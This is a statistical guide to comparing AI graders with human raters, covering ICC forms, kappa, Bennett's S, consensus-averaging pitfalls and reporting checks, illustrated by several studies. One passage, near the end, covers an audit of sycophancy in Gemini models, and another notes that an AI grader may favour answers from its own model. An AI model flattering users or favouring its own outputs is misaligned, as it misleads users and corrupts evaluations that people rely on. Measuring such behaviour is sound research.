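| ICC between two humans | AI with average of 2 humans | AI with average of 3 | AI with average of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
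| 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

For such an AI, the boost is at most about 0.07 with two humans and 0.10 with three. It is largest when human agreement is moderate.

Comparing the AI with the humans' majority vote also raises percent agreement and S. Suppose three humans and an AI each make the right yes/no decision on 80% of answers, with independent errors. Any two of them agree on 68% of answers, for an S of 0.36. But the humans' majority is right on 90% of answers, and the AI agrees with it on 74%, for an S of 0.48. With only two humans, there is no majority when they disagree. On answer 3 in the example above, one human deducted a point and the other didn't, so the AI's S with the consensus is 0.40 or 0.60 depending on how we break the tie.

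*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a larger panel. Nine computer science students and an AI model, Mistral Large, rated the readability of 124 pieces of code. The study measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha.

| Comparison | Alpha |
|---|---|
| All nine students with each other | 0.23 |
| AI with the median of all nine | 0.28 |
| One student with the median of the other eight | 0.40 |
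| Pairs of students, average | 0.18 |
| AI with each student, average | 0.11 |

A student scores higher than the AI when both are compared with a median (0.40 against 0.28), and also when both are compared with individuals. The AI looks better in the first two rows because only the AI is compared with a median there.

The opposite mistake is to compare each human with a consensus that includes their own marks. In the example with variances of 1, a human has an ICC of 0.86 with the average of two humans, because half of that average is their own mark. The equally noisy AI gets only 0.57.

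### Three courses, pair by pair

*Evaluating the Reliability and Agreement of Rubric-Guided LLM Scoring Versus Human Grading* (2026) reports ICC(3,1) for every pair of raters. Two instructors and ChatGPT used the same rubric, with five criteria worth 3 points each, to score 930 student responses from courses on prompt engineering, Photoshop and AI video production.

| Comparison | ICC(3,1) for the total | 95% interval |
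|---|---|---|
| Instructor 1 and instructor 2 | 0.819 | 0.797 to 0.839 |
| AI and instructor 1 | 0.700 | 0.666 to 0.732 |
| AI and instructor 2 | 0.767 | 0.739 to 0.792 |
| AI and the instructors' average | 0.763 | 0.735 to 0.789 |

The AI's average ICC with a single instructor is 0.73, 0.09 below the instructors' agreement with each other. Using the AI's ICC with the instructors' average rating would shrink the gap to 0.06, but an AI as consistent as an instructor should have reached 0.86 on that measure.

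These results fit the simple model of independent errors well. If the instructors are equally noisy, the first three rows imply that the AI's error variance is a little over twice an instructor's. The model then predicts an ICC of 0.764 between the AI and the instructors' average, and the study found 0.763.

On each of the five criteria, however, the AI's ICC with the instructors' average was higher than the instructors' ICC with each other. The study's abstract doesn't give the differences, but averaging alone could account for a difference of up to about 0.07. The AI's ICC with each individual instructor would show whether the AI agreed with them more closely than they agreed with each other.

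The study also tried correcting the AI's scores by fitting a straight line for each course to predict human scores from them. It fitted the lines on 70% of the responses and applied them to the rest. The average error fell from 1.62 to 1.22 points out of 15, but the ICC rose only from 0.774 to 0.782. A fitted line usually pulls scores towards the average, which reduces large errors but also narrows the spread of the AI's scores, and ICC(3,1) is lower when the raters' spreads differ. Agreement near grade thresholds was still imperfect after the correction.

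### Leaving one human out

With at least three humans, we can use an average fairly by setting one human aside, averaging the others' ratings, and comparing both the AI and the human we set aside with that average. We then repeat this for each human. He et al. use the median in the same way and advise having at least four raters, because the median of two ratings removes little noise.

*Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* publishes enough scores to make this comparison. In its first round, four physics instructors and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored ten handwritten answers. The scores give these results.

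| Comparison | Average ICC(3,1) |
|---|---|
| Pairs of instructors | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o with each instructor | 0.91 |
| Each instructor with the average of the other three | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o with the same averages of three | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o with the average of all four | 0.95 |

Comparing the last row with the first would give GPT-4o a lead of more than 0.05. Its lead is about 0.02 in the two fair comparisons, so most of the larger lead comes from averaging the instructors.

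Ten answers are also too few to trust such a small lead. One instructor gave the seventh answer 20 points, although the rubric's maximum was 18, so that score may be a misprint. Without that answer, average pairwise agreement is 0.92 both among the instructors and between GPT-4o and the instructors.

### Adding the AI to the panel

The physics study added GPT-4o to the instructors' panel as a fifth rater, which raised the ICC from 0.88 to 0.89 in the first round. The study describes these figures as the reliability of the raters' average score, but only the single-rater formula, ICC(2,1), reproduces them from the published scores. The averaged form would be about 0.97 with or without GPT-4o. The small rise is therefore not the automatic increase that comes from averaging over one more rater.

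A weak AI can hide in a panel. Four humans and an AI make ten pairs, and only four of those include the AI. Suppose the humans have an ICC of 0.80 with each other, the AI has an ICC of 0.60 with each human, and all five have the same spread. The panel's ICC is then

(6 × 0.80 + 4 × 0.60) / 10 = 0.72

The AI's shortfall of 0.20 appears as a drop of only 0.08. The averaged form falls even less, from 0.94 to 0.93.

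If the raters' spreads are similar, we can estimate the AI's own agreement from the two published figures:

AI with a human ≈ human ICC − (k / 2) × (human ICC − panel ICC)

where k is the number of raters including the AI. For one problem-solving criterion in the physics study's second round, the ICC was 0.60 for the instructors and about 0.45 with GPT-4o included. This suggests that GPT-4o's ICC with an individual instructor was only about 0.2.

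The second round used ten new answers and a more detailed checklist, and the instructors' ICC was 0.94. The study varied GPT-4o's temperature, which controls how random its output is, and its instructions, which sometimes included an example of a full-mark answer. With the example and the lowest temperature, the panel's ICC was 0.80, which many readers would call good. But GPT-4o's ICC with the instructors' average, calculated from the average scores in the study's tables, was only 0.63. GPT-4o gave one answer 3 points out of 20 where the instructors averaged 14.5, and another 13.25 where they averaged 6.75.

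On mid-level answers alone, the ICC fell from 0.89 for the instructors to 0.07 when GPT-4o was included. At the highest temperature, the reported ICC was 0.92 for all ten answers but 0.11 for the mid-level ones. The ICC calculated from the average scores is about 0.80, in line with the lower temperatures, so the 0.92 may be an error. Either way, a panel's ICC across all answers can be high even when the AI fails on the answers that are hardest to mark.

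### Four models on the Linux exam

Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues found an ICC(2,1) of 0.949 among the three instructors who marked the 1,200 Linux answers. They compared each AI model with the instructors' consensus using ICC(3,1), reasoning that an examiner can correct a constant offset. Each model graded the answers with and without the instructors' rubric.

| Model | ICC(3,1) without rubric | ICC(3,1) with rubric | Average error with rubric |
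|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 0.829 | 0.888 | 0.100 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.809 | 0.863 | 0.124 points |
| GPT 5.2 | 0.779 | 0.847 | 0.132 points |
| GLM 5 | 0.793 | 0.844 | 0.126 points |

The AI models agreed less with the consensus than the instructors did with each other (ICC 0.949), even though the comparison favours the models in two ways. ICC(3,1) ignores any constant offset in a model's scores, and the consensus is easier to agree with than a single instructor. Another instructor as consistent as these three would have scored about 0.97 against the consensus, so even Gemini's error variance was roughly four times an instructor's. The instructors' scores differed from each other by an average of only 0.028 points per question.

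The rubric raised every model's ICC by 0.05 to 0.07, while the best and worst models with the rubric differed by 0.04. A university using one of these models would therefore have gained at least as much from writing a good rubric as from switching models.

The study also concludes that agreement declines as questions become more complex, and recommends leaving the hardest two of its four levels to humans. Its results only weakly support this. With the rubric, Claude's ICC was 0.836 on the second level and 0.865 on the fourth, GPT's was highest on the second, and Gemini's stayed between 0.880 and 0.894. The study also doesn't report how well the instructors agreed with each other at each level. If they also agreed less on complex questions, lower AI agreement there would partly reflect that the answers are more difficult to mark.

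### Two runs of the same AI

AlGhamdi compared both of Claude Code's runs with the human marks on the same 15 papers. The runs correlated at 0.96 with each other and at 0.95 and 0.93 with the human marks, so by correlation the AI agreed with itself only slightly better than with the human. But the two runs differed from each other by 0.78 marks on average, while the first run differed from the human marks by 1.45, because the AI was more generous in a way that correlation does not measure.

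Running the AI several times and averaging the results would remove only the noise between runs. With a correlation of 0.96 between runs, removing all of that noise would raise the average correlation with the human from 0.94 to about 0.96. The AI would still give higher marks than the human, and any consistent quirks in its marking would remain. The correlation between runs also can't be used as an estimate of human agreement, because two runs of one model share quirks in a way that two lecturers don't.

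Total scores can also be repeatable even when marks on single questions vary. The AI gave the same mark twice on 72 of 75 multiple-choice ratings, but on only 5 of 15 drawings. The ICC for drawings was 0.52, with an interval of 0.01 to 0.80.

In the physics study, GPT-4o was much less repeatable. With the example and a temperature of 0.7, four identical requests to score one answer gave an average of 15.5 points out of 20 and a standard deviation of 7.1. The four instructors' scores for that answer had a standard deviation of 1.3. If each student will receive a mark from a single run, the study should compare single runs with single humans. Averaging several runs gives the AI the same kind of advantage that a human consensus gets from averaging several people's scores.

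### Is human agreement a ceiling?

An AI with no error can agree with a human more closely than two humans agree with each other. Human agreement is therefore not the highest score an AI could reach, although researchers often treat it that way and Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues call it a reliability ceiling. In the example where all the variances are 1, two humans have an ICC of 0.50. An AI with no error would have an ICC of 2 / (1 + 2) = 0.67 with either of them, because only the human's ratings contain error.

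A perfect AI can also agree with human markers less than they agree with each other, if the humans share errors. Suppose half of each human's error variance comes from a misconception that both learned from the same head examiner. Their ICC with each other rises to 0.75, but the perfect AI's ICC with each of them is still 0.67.

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the best possible model would score only about 0.85 on LMCA, a dataset for testing how well AI models judge arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI risk. The score is the correlation between a model's ratings of the 1,461 arguments and the experts' ratings, and noise in the experts' ratings limits how high it can go. Cooper rated all but 16 of the arguments and was the only rater for many of them.

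The correlation between perfect ratings and one expert's ratings is the square root of that expert's reliability. A ceiling of 0.85 therefore implies a reliability of about 0.72, and two equally reliable experts with independent errors would also correlate at about 0.72. A model whose ratings correlated at 0.80 with an expert's would agree with that expert more than a second such expert would, but could still improve.

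According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the 0.85 comes from about 50 arguments that four to six people rated independently and then discussed for seven to eight hours. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) explains that its ceiling estimates treat the final average rating as approximately correct. This assumes that the raters' remaining errors cancel out and that the 50 arguments resemble the rest. If discussion led the group to a shared mistake, the estimate would count it as correct.

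The same paper measures performance by loss, where lower is better. The estimated ceiling was a loss of 0.126 against Cooper's first ratings but 0.079 against the ratings Cooper had checked. Checking reduced that loss by more than a third, although the arguments were the same. Some of the improvement may be because the checked ratings were closer to the truth, and some because they were closer to the group's ratings.

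### When the humans barely agree

In *MedSkillAudit* (Hou, Lao and colleagues, 2026), an automated system reviewed 75 "skills", packages of instructions and code that AI agents use for medical research. Two experts also scored each skill from 0 to 100. The ICC(2,1) was 0.300 between the two experts and 0.449 between the system and the experts' consensus. Hou and colleagues present this as the system exceeding the human baseline.

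An equally noisy third expert would have scored about 0.36 against that consensus, so averaging explains a good part of the difference. The 95% intervals, 0.08 to 0.49 for the experts and 0.25 to 0.61 for the system, also overlap widely. On other measures, the experts agreed with each other more than the system agreed with their consensus. The experts chose the same one of four release categories for 37.3% of the skills, while the system matched their consensus for 29.3%. Weighted kappa was 0.270 for the experts and 0.215 for the system.

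Even if the system really did outperform these experts, that wouldn't show it was good enough. The experts had no joint practice session before scoring, and their scores differed by 13.8 points on average. The limits of agreement between the system and the consensus ran from −29 to +26 points. A skill needs 85 points for the top category and fails below 60, so a 29-point error could make a top-category skill fail. For academic writing skills, the system's ICC was −0.567 because it tended to give low scores to the skills the experts preferred.

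In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to messages about mental health. Their ICC ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across eight factors. On the factor with the lowest ICC, an AI that gave random ratings would score about zero, only 0.087 below the human baseline.

Jafari and colleagues interviewed the psychiatrists and concluded that they disagreed on principle, not through carelessness. One put safety first, another gave more weight to keeping the person engaged, and the third to cultural context. They disagreed most about responses on suicide and self-harm. An average of their ratings may therefore describe a response that none of them would endorse, and an AI that copied one psychiatrist perfectly would still disagree with the other two. Reporting the AI's agreement with each expert separately is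 more useful here. The university or company also has to decide which approach the AI should follow, which can't be determined from an agreement coefficient.

### Splitting answers by how much the humans agree

A single figure for the whole sample can hide differences in how the AI does on clear and disputed answers. He and colleagues therefore split three sets of software ratings by how closely the humans agreed. The sets were the readability ratings, 1,163 code summaries with three human ratings each, and 400 commit messages (the notes programmers write to explain a change) with six human ratings each.

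Over all items, the best AI judge from each original study scored below a held-out human rater. On disputed items, however, the AI often seemed to be ahead. For example, GPT-4 rated how well commit messages explained the reason for a change. On the half of the messages that people disagreed about most, its alpha with the median human rating was 0.63, compared with 0.40 among the humans. But a held-out human's alpha with the median of the other humans was 0.57, and the remaining difference of 0.06 wasn't statistically significant.

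Even with a fair baseline, GPT-4-turbo's lead over a held-out human on the most disputed summaries comes largely from how the researchers selected them. For ratings of how well these summaries covered the code, GPT-4-turbo's alpha with the human median was 0.41 to 0.45, while the held-out human's was about zero. Selecting summaries because the human ratings differ guarantees that those humans agree poorly with each other, but it doesn't force an outside rater to disagree with their median. To test this, He and colleagues put one of the three humans in the AI's place and selected the summaries on which the other two disagreed. That human had a lead of 0.39 to 0.48, larger than GPT-4-turbo's lead of 0.26 to 0.30 on the same summaries.

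Selection also distorts the comparison on clear items. If we choose items because all the humans gave the same rating, their agreement is perfect by definition, and an AI that ever disagrees with them will look worse. When He and colleagues set one human rater aside and let the other five choose the clear commit messages, that rater's alpha fell from 1.00 to 0.93 for describing the change and 0.76 for explaining it. GPT-4 was still significantly behind. For readability, a similar check cut Mistral Large's shortfall on clear items from 0.27 to 0.13, which was no longer significant. Studies should therefore use one group of humans to sort the items and another to measure agreement.

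He and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, and found that these newer models were not consistently better than the original judges. However, they reused the original studies' instructions, and those studies had picked their best judge after comparing several on the same ratings, which gives the older models an advantage. CodeVisionary, a newer method in which several AI agents negotiate a score, had an alpha of 0.52 with the students' median on readability, compared with 0.40 for a held-out student.

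### Testing the difference

To test whether the AI agrees with humans less than humans agree with each other, we can bootstrap the difference. For each resample of the answers, we calculate the average ICC between pairs of humans and subtract the average ICC between the AI and each human. The middle 95% of these differences is the confidence interval. If each student wrote several answers, we should resample students rather than individual answers.

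Computing an interval for the difference is better than checking whether two separate intervals overlap. Both ICCs come from the same answers, so a sample with an unusually wide spread raises both, and much of this effect cancels out in the difference. He and colleagues used 2,000 draws. For how well commit messages explained a change, alpha averaged 0.69 between humans and 0.65 between GPT-4 and a human. The interval for the difference was 0.01 to 0.07, so agreement with GPT-4 was slightly but detectably lower. For readability, the interval was −0.01 to 0.16, which is compatible with both no difference and a large one.

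To show that the AI is as good as a human, we have to decide in advance how large a shortfall is acceptable, and the whole interval has to be below that limit. An interval that includes zero isn't enough. GPT-4 would pass on the commit messages with a limit of 0.10, but the result would be inconclusive with a limit of 0.05. Resampling only the answers treats the human markers as fixed, so the result applies to those markers and not to markers in general.

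The alternative annotator test (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) allows the AI to fall short of a human by a set amount. It sets aside one human at a time and checks, for each answer, whether the AI or that human is closer to the remaining humans. Suppose the AI is closer on 35 of 100 answers, the human is closer on 40, and they tie on 25. The AI then does at least as well on 60% of answers and the human on 65%. If the allowed shortfall is 10 percentage points, the AI's 5-point shortfall is within it, but the standard error of the difference is about 9 points, so the AI doesn't pass. It would pass with the same percentages on 1,000 answers. The AI passes overall if it passes against at least half of the humans.

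The test gives a clear decision and works for both categorical and numerical ratings. But its standard is still how well humans agree with each other, so an AI can pass easily when the humans barely agree. The test also counts only which rater is closer, not by how much, so an AI that is usually slightly closer but occasionally wrong by 10 points could pass.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, uses regression instead. Its framework models each score as the result of several influences, such as the quality of the answer, who graded it and how long it is. Unlike an ICC, it can estimate why an AI and humans disagree. For example, if an AI deducts 1 point more than humans from short answers and 1 point less from long ones, its average offset may be zero, but a regression with a term for length would find the pattern. The framework can also check whether an AI grader favours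 answers from its own model, and it gives an uncertainty range for each effect. However, it finds only the patterns that the analyst includes in the model, and it needs enough answers of each kind to separate the influences.

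## Reporting agreement figures and checking published ones

Readers can spot an inflated S or a misleading ICC only if the paper includes the numbers behind it. *GRRAS checklist for reporting of studies of reliability and agreement* (2021) lists 15 things such a paper should contain, based on guidelines for health research that Kottner, Audigé and colleagues published in 2011. Under these guidelines, researchers should explain how they chose the sample and its size, what information the raters had, whether the raters worked independently and how experienced they were. Researchers should also give the uncertainty of each estimate and, if possible, put detailed results online.

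GRRAS doesn't prescribe a coefficient, and it predates AI graders. For an AI rater, a paper should report the model's version, instructions and settings in place of a human rater's training and experience. It should also give the number of runs and how often the model failed to return a score.

For point deductions, these details let a reader recalculate the main results.

| What to report | Why readers need it |
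|---|---|
| Numbers of items, students and raters, and who rated what | To find gaps, mixed columns and related ratings |
| How often each rater gave each deduction | To see how rare faults are and estimate chance agreement |
| Full cross-table for each pair of raters | To calculate any coefficient for that pair |
| Percent agreement, exact or within a stated tolerance | To compare raters on the same items |
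| Bennett's S and the number of categories, q | To convert S back into percent agreement |
| Exact form of the ICC, with its 95% interval | To know whether it ignores harshness or describes an average |
| Mean difference in points, and who is harsher | To see what the disagreement costs students |

A cross-table for a 10-point question has 121 cells, most of them empty, so it's easier to publish the ratings themselves, with a code for each student and question.

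### An invented example

Suppose 100 students each answer the same 3-point question. Two lecturers and an AI model mark the answers independently, in whole points. All the numbers are invented.

| Human 1 deducts | Human 2 deducts 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | AI deducts 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (50 answers) | 46 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 38 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 (22 answers) | 5 | 15 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 12 | 5 | 1 |
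| 2 (16 answers) | 0 | 3 | 12 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 (12 answers) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 9 |

The summary below follows from these counts. The brackets contain 95% intervals.

| Pair (invented data) | Exact agreement | S, q = 4 | ICC(3,1) | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 1 and human 2 | 83% | 0.77 (0.68 to 0.87) | 0.92 (0.89 to 0.95) | Human 2 deducts 0.03 points less |
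| Human 1 and AI | 67% | 0.56 (0.44 to 0.68) | 0.81 (0.73 to 0.87) | AI deducts 0.13 points more |

Two sentences are enough to interpret these figures. The AI gave the same deduction as human 1 on 67% of answers, while human 2 did so on 83%, and the AI's ICC with human 1 was also clearly lower than human 2's. The AI deducted 0.13 points more than human 1 on average, and took points off 12 of the 50 answers to which human 1 gave full marks.

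A complete report would add a row for the AI and human 2, which readers can't work out from the other two pairs.

Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, ask for the software as well as the model, type and definition of the ICC. Here those are two-way mixed, single rater and consistency. To choose the form, ten Hove and colleagues ask four questions:

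- Did each rater score several items, or did every item have its own raters?
- Will people use the scores as they stand, or only compare them with each other?
- Will the final score come from one rater or from an average?
- Did every rater score every item, and if not, how many raters did each item have?

In the example, based on the second question, ICC(2,1) seems the better fit if students receive the AI's marks unchanged. The mean differences are small, so ICC(2,1) rounds to the same values as ICC(3,1), 0.92 and 0.81.

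Ten Hove and colleagues also want researchers to publish the variances behind the ICC. For human 1 and the AI, the variance is 0.94 between answers, 0.006 between raters and 0.22 for the residual. A university that plans to average the two deductions can halve the residual to calculate the ICC of the average, which is 0.94 / (0.94 + 0.11), or 0.90. The noise in a single deduction is the square root of the residual variance, or about 0.47 points out of 3.

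### What "good" and "substantial" mean

Many papers give a coefficient a verbal rating. For the ICC, they often use Koo and Li's bands, but according to *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine*, most researchers follow an older, more generous scale by Cicchetti and Sparrow.

| Label | Koo and Li | Cicchetti and Sparrow |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | Below 0.50 | Below 0.40 |
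| Moderate or fair | 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.40 to 0.59 |
| Good | 0.75 to 0.90 | 0.60 to 0.74 |
| Excellent | Above 0.90 | 0.75 and above |

An ICC of 0.80 is therefore "good" on one scale and "excellent" on the other.

The usual labels for kappa come from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. They call values below zero poor, values up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. They called these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and introduced them to discuss a single example, the two neurologists who diagnosed multiple sclerosis. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* prefers a version by Altman, which calls everything up to 0.20 poor and renames the top two bands "good" and "very good".

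None of these cut-offs is based on the consequences of an error. Koo and Li write that no ICC value is a standard for acceptable reliability, and they offer their bands only for studies with at least 30 varied items and three raters. The same amount of disagreement can also get very different labels. Lin grouped exam questions by how much marking guidance their source published. The ICC between AI judges was 0.466 ("poor") on six questions with little or no guidance, and 0.953 and 0.944 ("excellent") on two groups with more detailed rubrics. But the gap between the highest and lowest judge was about the same in all three groups, at 0.08 to 0.09 of full marks. The ICC was low on those six questions because the judges gave nearly every answer a similar score.

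Kappa's labels don't apply to S, because the two coefficients measure improvement over different chance levels. The AI that never deducts has a kappa of zero and an S of 0.90, so the same ratings would be "slight" agreement by one coefficient and "almost perfect" by the other. The same S can also correspond to quite different percent agreement, depending on the number of categories. Ten Hove and colleagues warn that the label for a single dataset can range from poor to almost perfect depending on the coefficient, so researchers who want a good result can choose the coefficient that gives them one.

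A label also hides sampling error, so Koo and Li apply their bands to the 95% interval instead of the estimate. In the invented example, the AI's ICC of 0.81 is "good", but its interval of 0.73 to 0.87 is "moderate to good". *Benchmarking Inter-Rater Reliability Coefficients*, a chapter on AgreeStat's website, shows that a coefficient of 0.50 counts as "moderate" on all the usual scales, but isn't significantly different from zero with ten items, two raters and two categories. In the chapter's simulations, purely random ratings sometimes produced coefficients labelled "excellent".

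The chapter recommends calculating the probability that the true coefficient lies in each band. We add up these probabilities from the top band down until the total exceeds 95%, then use the label of the band where that happens. This makes it harder for a small study to get a high label, but the bands are still arbitrary.

### Rubric lines from the same answer

If two raters apply a 20-line rubric to 100 answers, they make 2,000 pairs of decisions. These pairs aren't independent, because one error in an answer can cause two mismatches. For example, one rater may record it as a wrong formula and the other as missing steps.

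The design effect measures how much this matters. If each answer has m rubric lines, and r is the correlation between disagreements on different lines of the same answer,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

With 20 lines and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, so the 2,000 decisions give about as much information as 690 independent ones. If the raters agree on 95% of the lines, the margin of error is 1.6 percentage points instead of the 1.0 given by the usual formula.

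If we bootstrap whole answers, we don't have to estimate r. Each time we draw an answer, we keep all 20 of its lines from both raters. Drawing single lines would separate related disagreements and make the interval too narrow.

When a study has several answers to each question, the questions may be the right unit to resample. Lin resampled whole questions because grades for the same question are related. The ICC(2,1) was 0.922 for 144 answers to 24 questions, with an interval of 0.815 to 0.966. A standard calculation that treats the answers as independent would give roughly 0.90 to 0.94. Non-normal scores may explain part of the difference, but the wider interval is the safer guide to how the judges would do on new questions. With only four or five questions, resampling whole questions is also unreliable because there are too few of them.

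Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, measures this effect in an audit of sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to flatter users or agree with them too readily. The audit covers 8,830 responses from eight versions of Google's Gemini models, but only 350 prompts. Scores for responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.171. With about 25 responses per prompt, the design effect was 5.15, so the sample was equivalent to about 1,716 independent responses. Keough warns that the published intervals are therefore about 2.3 times too narrow.

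### A kappa of 0.78 from nine cases

An AI judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, scored all the responses in this audit. To check it, five people rated 73 responses, chosen mainly because the judge's repeated votes on them varied. Keough compared the judge's verdicts with the human consensus and found a kappa of 0.78 (95% interval 0.42 to 1.00), which is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale.

The interval is so wide because the humans found only nine of the responses sycophantic. The paper doesn't print the cross-table but gives enough figures to rebuild it. The judge flagged six of the nine (66.67%) and none of the other 64.

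| | Judge flags | Judge passes |
|---|---|---|
| Humans find sycophancy | 6 | 3 |
| Humans find none | 0 | 64 |

Agreement is 70 out of 73, or 95.9%, and S is 0.92. A judge that never flagged anything would have agreed on 87.7% and had an S of 0.75. If the real judge had missed one more case, kappa would have fallen to 0.69, but S only to 0.89. Because only nine responses were sycophantic, the share of sycophantic responses that the judge catches could be from about 30% to 93%.

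The rebuilt table gives kappa a standard error of roughly 0.12. The probability that the true kappa is above 0.80 is about 43%, and that it is above 0.60, about 93%. The second figure is just short of the 95% required by the AgreeStat chapter's rule, so the agreement would count as "moderate" under that rule.

The kappa also measures agreement only on whether a response passed. The audit's main results use sycophancy scores from 1 to 5, for which the judge's correlation with the average human rating was just 0.23. Keough tells readers not to treat the 0.78 as evidence about the scores.

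Agreement among the humans was lower. On the verdict, Keough reports an average kappa of 0.58 for nine of the ten pairs of raters, and 0.52 for all ten. The tenth pair had a kappa of zero because one rater gave the same label to all 18 responses both rated. Keough calls this kappa undefined, but that is true only if the other rater also gave that label to all 18. If the other rater's labels varied, zero is correct and 0.52 is the better summary. On the scale from 1 to 5, average kappa was 0.21. These figures compare individuals with each other, while the judge was compared with a consensus, so they can't show that the judge did better than a person.

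The raters weren't an independent panel either. Keough was one of the five, and three others were family members, or possibly two if the count of three includes someone already listed. The paper discloses this, so readers can decide how much weight to give the human ratings.

An earlier version of the paper reported much higher human agreement, with a Fleiss' kappa (an extension of kappa to more than two raters) of 0.71 among three main raters. Keough withdrew the figure because no grouping of the released ratings reproduced it. It apparently came from an early draft that used 18 responses and left out a fourth rater who agreed with nobody. Choosing raters after seeing how well they agree will nearly always raise the coefficient. For all five raters, on the responses they all scored, Fleiss' kappa was 0.31.

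Keough also withdrew two figures for how well the AI judge agreed with itself, 0.88 for older Gemini models and 0.49 for newer ones. The 0.49 came from a different judge's votes on 200 responses. The right judge's votes give 0.81 and 0.84, so the apparent drop in reliability was an error.

### Checks from the paper alone

Readers can often calculate missing figures with simple algebra. Here P is percent agreement written as a proportion, and q is the number of categories.

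| The paper gives | The reader can calculate |
|---|---|
| P and q | S = (qP − 1) / (q − 1) |
| S and q | P = S + (1 − S) / q |
| P and S | q = (1 − S) / (P − S) |
| P and kappa | Chance agreement = (P − kappa) / (1 − kappa) |

For the AI in the invented example, P is 0.67 and q is 4, so S is 1.68 / 3, or 0.56. Working back from P and S, q is 0.44 / 0.11, or 4. If q is far from a whole number, or larger than the number of options the raters had, something is wrong. This check needs precise figures when agreement is high. If P is 0.96 and S is 0.95, both rounded, q could be any whole number from three up.

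The last row of the table shows how skewed the ratings were. For the Gemini judge, chance agreement is about 81%. Two raters who flag items equally often would have that level of chance agreement if each flagged about 10% of the items, or about 90%. In fact, the humans flagged 12% and the judge flagged 8%.

Percent agreement also has to fit the number of items. With 50 items, each item is worth 2 percentage points, so agreement can't be 93%. If a paper reports that figure, some ratings may be missing, the figure may be an average over several pairs of raters, or someone may have made a mistake.

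The width of a confidence interval should also match the sample size. Koo and Li describe a hypothetical study that measures 35 patients three times and finds an ICC of 0.78, with an interval of 0.72 to 0.84. For 35 patients, the F method gives about 0.65 to 0.87, and an interval as narrow as theirs would require roughly 100 patients. In a real paper, a mismatch like this may mean that the analyst treated related ratings as independent.

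Readers checking a published ICC should also look at who the "raters" are. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* uses the single-rater form, ICC(2,1), to compare people with AI models. But one "rater" is the average of 12 people and the other is the average of six models, so the result doesn't describe how well one model agrees with one person. The items also come from six different benchmarks, and the paper warns that pooling them can hide large differences between benchmarks.

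The methods section should state whether the analyst used the raters' original scores or scores they revised after discussion. If a paper doesn't report this, or doesn't mention raters and items it excluded, its figures can pass every arithmetic check and still be wrong. A Fleiss' kappa of 0.71 is possible for three raters, and only the released ratings showed that it was not the correct value for these three.
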